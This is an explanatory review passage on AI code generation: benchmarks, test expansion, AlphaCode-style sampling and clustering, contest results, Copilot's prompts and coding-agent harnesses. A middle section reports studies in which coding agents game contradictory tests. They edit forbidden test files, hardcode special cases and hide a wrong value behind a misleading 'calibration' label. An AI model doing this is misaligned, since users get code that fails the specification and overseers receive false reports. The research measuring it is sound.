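| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Undo a cipher that rotates groups of three letters | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Extra samples help a little on the easy problem and a lot on the medium one. Even a hundred samples usually include no correct solution to the hard one.

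### The 2021 results, and HumanEval today

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and 70.2% with 100 samples. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten samples would have solved 97%, but the measured pass@10 was 47%. With one sample, GPT-3 solved none of the problems and GPT-J solved 11.4%. A Codex model with only 300 million parameters, a twentieth of GPT-J's size, solved 13.2%. The largest free model from Tabnine, then a leading autocomplete product, solved 2.6%.

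According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the best scores on both HumanEval and MBPP had risen to about 95% by 2024–2025, and the two benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. Contamination is another reason to distrust high scores. Writing HumanEval's problems by hand kept them out of Codex's training data, but they have been public since 2021. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with open training collections, and that models score higher on the overlapping problems.

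HumanEval is still useful when the absolute score matters less. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses it as one of the benchmarks in a study of pretraining. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to compare six ways of organising the models that write a program, because its problems and tests stay fixed while the method changes.

### What happened when researchers added tests

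Seven or eight tests per problem are few enough that wrong programs can easily pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates more tests, to measure how much this mattered.

For each HumanEval problem, EvalPlus showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs and had it propose about 30 difficult new ones. A simpler program made around a thousand variations, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Running the reference solution on each input gave the expected output. Since a docstring may not rule out senseless inputs, the team also wrote explicit input conditions for 83 problems and discarded inputs that violated them. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by their count, to 764.

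Every leading model of the time lost ground. These are the percentages solved with one greedy sample:

| Model | HumanEval | With the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| StarCoder | 34.1 | 29.3 |

Relative to the original scores, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9% across the 26 models. The ranking also changed, with WizardCoder and Phind both beating ChatGPT on the larger set of tests but not on the original.

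One incorrect program that passed the original tests was ChatGPT's solution to a problem about finding the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorted them correctly but then converted them to a set to remove duplicates, and Python sets have no guaranteed order. Python returns very small numbers from a small set in ascending order, so results such as 2, 3, 4 looked right. An added test used the numbers 6, 8 and 1, and the program returned them out of order.

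Most of the extra tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per problem that caught nearly as many faulty programs, so the choice of inputs evidently matters more than the number of tests. GPT-4 scored 78.0 on this reduced set.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One that was meant to check dates rejected 31 December 1999. It was missing a pair of brackets, so it applied the 30-day limit to every month, and none of the original tests included a date that revealed the error. A reference solution is one programmer's reading of the description, and tests generated from it repeat any mistake it contains. The EvalPlus team therefore rewrote and retested all the solutions before generating tests from them.

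EvalPlus later extended MBPP in the same way, with about 35 times as many tests, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Beyond Passing Tests* now considers even the enlarged versions useful only for comparison with older work.

### When the tests contradict the description

HumanEval's tests are hidden from the model, but a coding agent can often read the tests it has to pass. It can then write a program that fits the tests without following the description. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this, because such a program passes just as a correct one does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects it by deliberately making the tests contradict the description.

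ImpossibleBench took 103 hard contest problems and 349 real GitHub issues and used a model to alter their tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value, such as requiring a prime checker to return `False` for 7. A "conflicting" change adds a test that contradicts the correct one. No program that follows the description can pass either version, so the share of tasks passed measures how often a model satisfied the tests instead of the description. The tested models were instructed not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

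OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on GitHub issues, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others added a special case for the tested input, or counted how many times the program had called a function and returned a different answer the second time. In one task, where a value had to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any string.

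Some of the altered GitHub tasks had broken test files. Zhong and colleagues had checked each task by confirming that the project's real fix failed the altered tests, as it should, but the real fix also fails when the test file is broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, dropped 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. A model can hardly pass a broken test file without editing it, so the published rates are, if anything, too low.

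The instructions made a large difference. On conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 passed 92% with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest, while OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% with the strictest. Letting models end a task by flagging it for a human also helped. GPT-5's pass rate on conflicting GitHub tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

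All of those models are from 2025 or earlier. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions the same 20 small Python tasks, each under three levels of pressure. Four tests agreed with the description and a fifth contradicted it. The instructions stated that the task counted as accepted only when all tests passed, and that the agent must not change the test file. In 64% of 2,640 attempts, the agent edited the file or wrote a program that satisfied the contradicting test. The newest versions differ sharply from one another:

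| Family | Last version before July 2026 | Rate | Latest version tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5 | 80% | Haiku 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT | GPT-5.5 | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% |
| Gemini | 3.5 Flash | 100% | 4 Argon | 13% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus | 68% | 3.8 Max | 17% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 67% | V4.1 Flash | 43% |
| Kimi | K2.6 | 83% | K3.1 Pro | 90% |

Some of these pairs differ in size as well as age. Misunderstanding can't explain the high rates, since 99% of the programs that satisfied the wrong test also passed the four correct ones. The rates may have declined because developers trained the behaviour away or because newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested, and Ozer and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

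The instructions are part of the problem, because they required the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests without giving either priority. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran the same tasks on seven models with one added sentence that gave the description priority and allowed the agent to leave the faulty test failing. None of the 280 attempts satisfied the wrong test. In the matching runs without that sentence, five of the seven models satisfied it 88% of the time. However, an explicit priority had not been enough for GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench's GitHub issues, so Ozer and Nti's result, which comes from functions a few lines long, may not carry over to large repositories.

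Fitting a program to a faulty test does less harm if the agent reports it. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of the 83 attempts where it fitted its program to the test, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. In one case, a test for a temperature converter required 100 °C to convert to 210 °F instead of 212 °F. GPT-5.6 Sol added the wrong value to its program, described it to the user as a "calibration expectation", and correctly reported that all the tests passed.

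Such conflicts can sometimes be found before an agent starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns the description into a formal specification and the tests into formal statements. The proof checker Lean then verifies any proof that no program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system missed 8.1% of conflicts, while a language model acting as a judge missed 39.8%. The proof applies to the formal version of the description, so it may not hold for the original if the translation from English is inaccurate.

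## Generating many programs and choosing among them

Drawing many samples helps a user only if she can find a correct one among them, and she rarely has hidden tests to identify it. Codex-S, the version of Codex fine-tuned on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample per problem. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, so choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have more than doubled the share solved.

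### Ranking programs without running them

The cheapest way to choose uses probabilities that the model has already computed. For each problem, Chen and colleagues picked the sample y with the highest mean log-probability given the prompt x:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the program, so the rule selects the program whose tokens have the highest average log-probability under the model. It solved 44.5% of the problems, which is more than a single sample solves but 33 points below the share for which at least one sample was correct. The rule suits an autocomplete tool, which has no tests to run and would overwhelm the developer if it showed a hundred suggestions.

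Dividing by the length matters because every token adds a negative number to the sum, so the plain sum favours short programs. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a sum of −2.2, while thirty tokens at 0.9 give −3.2, even though each token in the longer program is more probable. This bias is probably why ranking by the sum sometimes did slightly worse than picking at random.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model to write docstrings from code, then chose the program for which that model gave the user's docstring the highest probability. This worked better than choosing at random but worse than choosing by mean log-probability.

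Researchers have since tried many other rules. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) sorts them into four families, which rank programs by their probability, by how well their meaning matches the request, by the results of running them, or by a language model's verdict. Another option is to choose the program most similar to the other samples. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) tested this on HumanEval, scoring each ranking 1 if the first correct program was in first place, 1/2 if it was in second, and so on. For one Codex model, ranking by mean log-probability scored 0.604 on average, and the best rule based on similarity between samples scored slightly higher, at 0.633.

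In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), asking a model to reflect on its own programs often led to worse choices than picking at random. Ranking the programs by the model's internal signals matched or beat the other methods in most settings. Even so, *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) notes that on EvalPlus's enlarged versions of HumanEval and MBPP, a correct program is often among the samples but not ranked first.

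Running the programs gives much better information, and contest problems make this easy because the statement includes a few example inputs with their answers. Chen and colleagues tried it on APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems. They drew 1,000 samples per problem from Codex and kept those that passed three example tests. On the introductory problems, a random sample was correct 4.1% of the time, and a random sample from the filtered set was correct 22.8% of the time. This was close to the highest rate any selection method could have reached, since only 25.0% of the problems had a correct program among the thousand samples. On the hardest problems, filtering raised the rate from 0.02% to 3.0%, close to the limit of 3.2%, which was low because Codex hardly ever wrote a correct program for them.

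### How AlphaCode worked

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, applied the same idea on a far larger scale. Li and colleagues had it generate up to a million programs per problem and submit at most ten.

The AlphaCode team first trained models of up to 41 billion parameters on 715 GB of GitHub code in twelve programming languages. Models trained only on this code could solve very few contest problems, so the team fine-tuned them on CodeContests, a dataset they built for the purpose. It has 13,328 training problems with, on average, more than 900 human submissions each, of which roughly a third are correct. To make use of the incorrect submissions too, the team added a line above each problem that labeled the solution that followed as correct or incorrect. When AlphaCode was given a new problem, they always set this label to correct.

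Li and colleagues also changed the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to give some probability to every human solution in the data, but solving a problem takes only one correct program. They therefore used a method called GOLD, in which the model learns most from tokens to which it already assigns high probability and largely ignores the rest. The loss on unseen problems was a poor guide to progress. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it began to rise after about 50,000 steps, which normally means that training has gone on too long, yet the number of problems the model solved kept rising.

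Generating a million programs is of little use if they are nearly identical. To vary its samples, AlphaCode wrote half in Python and half in C++, used a fairly high temperature, and included a random difficulty rating and random tags, such as "brute force" or "number theory", in each prompt. The tags made a difference on a problem that gives a prime P and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. A program can search for them with a loop, but 2 and P − 1 always work for primes from 5 upwards, because both leave a remainder of 1. Out of 2,048 samples, 9 were correct with the tag "brute force" and 29 with "number theory". Sampling speed also mattered, and one change to the network let each chip draw almost thirteen times as many samples per second without reducing the share of problems solved.

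AlphaCode then ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed over 99% of them. For about a tenth of the problems, no program passed. For many others, thousands of programs remained, and a random ten of them might all contain the same mistake.

To avoid that, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write new test inputs from the problem statement. This model didn't supply correct answers, so AlphaCode could use the inputs only to find programs that behaved alike, not to check whether they were correct. It ran the surviving programs on the new inputs, grouped those with identical outputs into clusters, and submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Some of the generated inputs broke the rules of the problem, but even those could separate programs that worked differently. Starting with the largest clusters worked best, perhaps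 because correct programs all behave the same while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

### A small example of filtering and clustering

Suppose the task is to print the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the statement gives one example: for 3 1 2, the answer is 2. A model writes 100,000 programs, and 1,000 of them pass the example. They follow four different rules, of which only "second-largest distinct value" is correct. The input-writing model proposes two new lists:

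| What the program prints | Programs | Output for 5 5 3 | Output for 8 2 6 4 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second value from the top after sorting | 700 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle value after sorting | 240 | 5 | 4 |
| Second-largest distinct value | 40 | 3 | 6 |
| Last number in the list | 20 | 3 | 1 |

Neither list alone distinguishes all four rules, but the outputs from both lists together do. Ten programs drawn at random from the 1,000 would include a correct one about 34% of the time, whereas with clustering the third program submitted is correct.

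Only 40 in 100,000 programs were correct before filtering, which removed most of the incorrect ones. Clustering would have failed if neither new list had contained repeated numbers, because programs following the first and third rules would then have formed one cluster of 740, most of them wrong.

### What AlphaCode achieved

Li and colleagues measure such a system by n@k, the percentage of problems it solves when it may write k programs per problem and submit n of them. It must choose the n programs using only information a contestant can see, which excludes the hidden tests. If n equals k, the system submits every program, and the measure is pass@k.

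With ten submissions, the 41-billion-parameter model solved these percentages of the 117 problems in the CodeContests validation set:

| Samples per problem | Filtering | Filtering and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 21.0 |
| 10,000 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 100,000 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of programs AlphaCode sampled raised the share of problems solved by a few percentage points, so further progress by sampling alone would soon have required too much compute. Better models gained more from each increase. Clustering helped about as much as the last tenfold increase. When the researchers submitted ten programs without filtering, extra samples brought no benefit. Even with filtering and clustering, AlphaCode still failed to submit a correct program for many problems where it had generated one.

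In a better-known test, Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. The site's own tests graded the submissions. On average AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field, and its results in single contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%. No program had previously competed at the level of an ordinary contestant. Codeforces penalises late answers, so the ranking depends on how quickly the hardware could have generated the samples. The average would have been 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalty and 77.2% with the largest.

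### Wrong programs that passed, and the check for copying

Generating more programs also makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass every hidden test by exploiting gaps in the test suite. If one sample in 100,000 is such a program, a system that draws a hundred samples will almost never produce one, but a system that draws a million probably will. Consistent with this, the extra tests in EvalPlus lowered pass@100 more than pass@1.

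To measure how often wrong programs pass the tests, Li and colleagues took 50 problems from each dataset that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and checked one passing program for each by hand. They found that 30% of the programs were wrong on HumanEval, 60% on APPS, and 62% on the first version of CodeContests. The Codex results on APPS therefore probably include many wrong programs.

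The team then made new tests by altering existing inputs, as EvalPlus later did, and kept an input only if 30 correct human solutions gave the same output for it. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests. The share of passing programs that were wrong fell to 4%. Another 42% of the passing programs were correct in principle but too slow for the contest's time limit. The percentages in the table above are therefore too high by contest standards, though this does not affect the Codeforces ranking.

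A high score would also mean little if AlphaCode had copied its answers. All its training data was public by 14 July 2021, and every validation and test problem appeared later. Li and colleagues also measured the longest stretch of text that each of 50 correct C++ and 50 correct Python programs shared with the training data, and did the same for human solutions. The overlaps were similar. Under 1% of AlphaCode's programs shared more than 600 characters with a CodeContests solution, against about 3% of the human ones. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading the input, and when the researchers examined 50 programs piece by piece, they found no copied core logic. Text matching can't detect a borrowed method that has been rewritten, but human contestants routinely borrow methods too, and the rules allow it.

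### AlphaCode 2 and its scoring model

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode based on Gemini Pro, a general-purpose model. Like the original, AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million samples per problem, then filtered and clustered them. The samples were C++ programs from several differently fine-tuned versions of Gemini. Filtering removed about 95% of them, leaving some 50,000 per problem, and the system kept only the ten largest clusters.

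AlphaCode 2 added a scoring model, a second copy of Gemini Pro fine-tuned to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely a program is to be correct. When choosing from a cluster, AlphaCode 2 submitted the program with the highest score. The original AlphaCode had no such estimate to guide this choice. Scoring can help because programs that give the same outputs on every generated input may still differ in speed or on a rare case.

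On 77 problems from recent Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% within ten attempts, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and ranked above an estimated 85% of participants. Most of the improvement probably came from the better underlying model rather than better selection, because AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's results with a million. Google DeepMind considered the system too costly to run at scale and too dependent on being able to filter out bad programs.

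### Reasoning models take over the checking

The next advance came from models that use more computation on each program. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning makes the chains that lead to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this approach with AlphaCode-style selection. On simulated Codeforces contests, GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was rated 808, better than 11% of competitors, while OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was rated 1673, better than 89%.

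OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, by training o1 further on programming and adding a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. Each IOI problem has subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The system drew 10,000 samples for each subtask. The model wrote programs that generated random inputs and others that checked whether those inputs were valid, and software clustered the samples by their outputs on 256 inputs. The software then ranked the clusters by a learned score, with deductions for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same cluster. OpenAI tuned the size of the deductions on problems from previous years.

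In the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. Choosing the 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection method added almost 60 points. However, it missed much better programs among the samples. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the model would have hardly needed to select and would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

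OpenAI's next model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and had no hand-built selection procedure of this kind. It scored 396 on the same problems within the limit of 50 submissions, and its Codeforces rating was 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi. During training, o3 learned to check its own work. When a fast solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program, ran both on small random inputs and compared the answers. This resembles AlphaCode's clustering, except that the model does it while still working on a single sample, so it can fix an error instead of only discarding the program.

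OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, and o3 had more training and newer data than o1-ioi, so the comparison doesn't show that selection would add nothing to o3. OpenAI still used selection with o3, drawing 1,024 samples per problem and submitting the 50 that had used the most computation. The training only made a complicated selection rule unnecessary.

### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 an OpenAI system won gold at the IOI, where only 5 of 330 human participants did better. The Decoder reports that the system was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for contests.

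The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) followed in September. Teams of three university students have five hours to solve 12 problems, and a problem counts only if a program passes every hidden test. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Google's Gemini also reached gold level, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it solved within half an hour a problem that no student team solved. The university team that took the last of the four gold medals solved nine problems (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*).

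Models that anyone can download soon reached the same level, partly by returning to AlphaCode's methods. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined an open reasoning model with mass sampling, clustering by behaviour and ranking, and reached the gold threshold on the 2025 IOI problems. In March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* presented a model with only 30 billion parameters that reached gold level on both the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems.

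Ficek and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia then ran a system on the 2026 IOI problems during the contest. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.3 and a gold medal required 361.1. In each of the first four rounds, the system wrote 200 programs per problem and submitted ten that differed from one another. The next prompt included the subtask scores and three earlier programs, so the model could work on whatever was still unsolved. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on 100 generated inputs, ranked them with a scoring script the model had written, and submitted the top ten.

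Choosing and revising programs still improved this system's results greatly. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version scored 304 points with one program per problem, 344 after the first round of ten submissions and 502 after five rounds. The run used up to 760 high-end processors, and the IOI did not supervise it. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe it as a comparison under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

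In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat the human finalists in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the algorithm division, programs must compute exact answers efficiently. In the heuristic division, they must get the best possible score on an open-ended task. A year earlier, an OpenAI model had come second in the heuristic division, and OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division. The 2026 system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The organisers had picked a heuristic task that they expected to favour humans. It was an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

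Generating many programs also works for heuristic tasks. Sakana AI reports that its agent, which used a large amount of computation across several companies' models, came first in an earlier AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 people. Choosing among candidates is easier in heuristic contests than in algorithm contests, because a system can run each candidate on sample inputs and compare their scores.

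### How much contest skill carries over

Contest problems suit this approach unusually well because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they are self-contained, carefully written and usually well tested. Each step of AlphaCode's selection depends on one of these features. The examples make filtering possible, the exact input format lets a model generate new inputs, and the judge gives a verdict on each successive submission.

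An issue such as "Exporting a filtered table drops the last row" offers little help in choosing among programs. It includes no example output, and a test input would have to be a running copy of the project with a filtered table in it. A maintainer won't read ten pull requests to find the good one. The project's existing tests can eliminate programs that break something else, but they evidently don't cover the missing row, since they didn't catch the bug. A coding agent can write the missing test itself, much as o3 wrote a slow program to check a fast one, but any misreading of the issue would carry over into the test, whereas the printed examples in a contest would often expose it.

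In another respect, contests are harder than most everyday work. According to Google DeepMind, a contestant has to discover the method, whereas a user making an ordinary coding request usually says what to write. But contest programs are short, with a median of 606 characters for solutions in CodeContests, and nobody has to maintain them. A top result therefore shows that a system can invent a difficult algorithm and implement it correctly from a complete description, but it is much weaker evidence that the system can navigate a large repository or work out what a vague request means.

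OpenAI's 2025 comparison offers some direct evidence on how far contest skill transfers, because it also tested the models on SWE-bench Verified and on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks that span several files and have no public tests to filter on. Between an early version of o1 and the final one, the Codeforces rating rose from 1258 to 1673, which moved the model from the 62nd to the 89th percentile. Its success rate rose by only 3 points on Astra, to 64%, and by 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. The step from o1 to o3 added another 22.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. The two kinds of skill improved together, but at very different rates. These results don't establish that practice on contest problems caused the gains elsewhere, because o3 had more training of every kind. Ficek and colleagues, who trained their models specifically for contests, warn that their findings may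 not hold outside them.

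## From editor suggestions to coding agents

Programming contestants get a complete problem statement, but developers using the first version of GitHub Copilot usually wrote no request. As they typed code, an editor extension built a prompt from nearby text. The underlying model, Codex, was trained on a large amount of public code, none of which described their projects, so the usefulness of its suggestions depended heavily on what the extension sent.

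### How the first Copilot built its prompt

The programmer thakkarparth007, in *copilot internals*, took apart an early version of the extension (1.57) and printed a real prompt from it. The cursor was in a file named `app.py`, at the end of a half-written function. In outline, the extension sent this:

```
# Path: codeviz\app.py
# Compare this snippet from codeviz\predictions.py:
# (lines from predictions.py, each turned into a comment)
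(the code in app.py above the cursor)
```

Copilot also sent the two lines of `app.py` after the cursor, as a separate suffix. About 70% of the text in the main part of the prompt came from `predictions.py`, a file the developer wasn't editing. That file defined functions that `app.py` used, which explains how Copilot could suggest the right names from elsewhere in a project.

To find such snippets, the extension looked through other files in the same programming language. It slid a window of 60 lines over each one and compared every position with the file she was editing, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

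$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two pieces of code. Suppose one contains `load`, `prices`, `path`, `open` and `csv`, and the other contains `open`, `csv`, `path`, `rows` and `reader`. They share three of seven distinct words, so the similarity is 0.43. The measure ignores word order and meaning, but it is very quick to compute. The extension kept the most similar window from each file, and these snippets had to fit with the other material within a fixed number of tokens. By default, the extension reserved about 15% of the prompt for the text after the cursor.

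GitHub (2023) reports that a very low similarity threshold for including snippets gave the best suggestions in its tests, because even a poor match helped more than none. Adding snippets from open tabs raised the share of suggestions that developers accepted by a relative 5%, so a rate of 30%, for example, would have become 31.5%. Copilot left everything after the cursor out of the prompt until it used a model that could fill in the middle.

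### Which suggestions the developer saw

The extension didn't request suggestions while the developer was typing fast. In the middle of a line, it sent a request only if the cursor was followed by nothing but blank space, closing brackets and similar characters. It also estimated whether a request was worthwhile with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The 11 features included the programming language, whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. The extension sent no request if the score was below 15%.

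The weights were in the extension's own code. A closing parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of −0.999, and an opening one had +0.932. With everything else equal, the odds were therefore about seven times higher after an opening parenthesis than after a closing one ($e^{1.931} \approx 6.9$), which makes sense because the code after an opening parenthesis still has to be written.

The extension requested only one to three completions from the model for the grey text at the cursor, to keep the delay short. It requested ten for a separate panel that the developer had to open. Copilot then discarded completions that repeated themselves, such as `foo = foo = foo`, and those that the developer had already typed. Neither check ran the code, so Copilot displayed wrong suggestions the same way as correct ones.

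### What an acceptance rate measures

The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. It measures how often suggestions look useful when developers read them, so a company can use it to compare two ways of building prompts. It is poor evidence that the code is correct, because developers can accept a plausible mistake without noticing it.

The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the tool shows. For example, developers might accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If the company then hides 30 that look unpromising, three of which developers would have accepted, they accept 27 of 70. The rate rises from 30% to 39%, even though the model hasn't improved and developers get slightly less help. Hiding suggestions may still be worthwhile, because reading bad ones takes time.

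Developers often accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. The extension therefore checked whether accepted text was "still in code" after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, and 2, 5 and 10 minutes. It counted how many words would have to change to turn the suggestion into the current text, and the suggestion counted as still in code if that number was less than half its length in words. A ten-word suggestion with four words replaced would pass, even if one of those four had caused a bug. GitHub also measured success by the number of characters retained, which gives long suggestions more weight than short ones. Ten minutes is often too short to find bugs, since many appear only when somebody runs the program on unusual data.

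### How a coding agent works

Autocomplete calls the model once and leaves the rest to the developer. A coding agent calls it again and again, and the software around the model carries out what the model writes. At step t, the model reads a context $c_t$, which at first contains general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It then writes an action $a_t$, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, obtains an output $o_t$, and adds both to the context:

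$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

The model still only predicts tokens, but some of the tokens it reads now come from the project itself, including error messages about code it just wrote. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a command, or when it reaches a limit on time or tokens.

Take a small feature request as an example: "Let people choose the separator when they export a table. Excel in Germany expects semicolons." The project contains this function, which writes a table to a file with commas between the values:

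```
def export_csv(table, path):
    with open(path, "w", newline="") as f:
        writer = csv.writer(f)
        writer.writerow(table.columns)
        writer.writerows(table.rows)
```

An agent might proceed like this:

| Step | What the model does | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for `csv.writer` in all files | One match, in `export.py` |
| Read | Opens `export.py` and `cli.py`, which handles typed commands | The text of both files |
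| Plan | Lists three jobs: a new argument, a new `--separator` option, a test | Nothing to run |
| Edit | Adds a `separator` argument, the option, and a test that expects `name;price` | Confirmation of the edits |
| Test | Runs all the project's tests | The new test passes and an old one fails |
| Revise | Changes the argument to `separator=","` | Confirmation of the edit |
| Test | Runs all the tests again | All pass |
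| Submit | Commits the change and opens a pull request with a description | A link to the pull request |

The old test failed with the error `export_csv() missing 1 required positional argument: 'separator'` in `backup.py`. The project's nightly backup used the same function. The request hadn't mentioned backups, and the agent hadn't opened that file. Once the error was in the agent's context, the repair was easy, because making the comma the default separator leaves every existing use of the function unchanged.

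When a program fails a test, an agent uses the failure to revise it, whereas AlphaCode would have discarded the program, so the agent needs far fewer attempts. The agent also depends on the project having the right tests. If nobody had written a test for the backup, the first version would have passed every test, and the pull request would have broken the backup that night.

Long loops are expensive because the model rereads the whole context at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth call reads 100,000 tokens, and the 50 calls together read about 2.5 million. Providers can store and reuse much of the work on the repeated part, which lowers the price. Even so, the cost depends heavily on what the harness keeps in the context and what it shortens or drops.

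### How much the harness matters

A coding agent's published score depends on both the model and the harness, although leaderboards often name only the model. Some reported gaps between harnesses are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks, in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 52.1% in one harness, using 256.9 million input tokens, and 57.8% in another, using 3.9 million.

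Comparisons like these need a baseline from repeated runs, because an agent's score also varies between runs of the same model in the same harness. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and an agent always solves 300, never solves 100 and has an even chance on the other 100. Between two identical runs, about 50 tasks will switch between solved and unsolved, and the total scores will typically differ by one or two percentage points. A researcher who changed the harness between the runs could easily attribute those 50 changes to the new harness.

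Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a deliberately minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. As a baseline, they also repeated runs without changing anything. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Where the data could set an upper limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. No harness was best for all the models.

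There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another. *Position* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of coding benchmarks, points out that developers train models with particular tools and command formats, so a harness can suit one model and not another. This is a likely reason for the exceptions, and it fits the Qwen team's finding that training in one harness transferred poorly to others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also mentions a leaderboard on which one model's score differed by nearly 48 points between harnesses. A gap that size probably means that one of the harnesses hardly worked with the model.

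The harness matters more when the context is nearly full. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness. One gave the model the full record of its work, and the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or got stuck. The second configuration completely solved more tasks on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro when the context had little room, but the two performed similarly when there was plenty.

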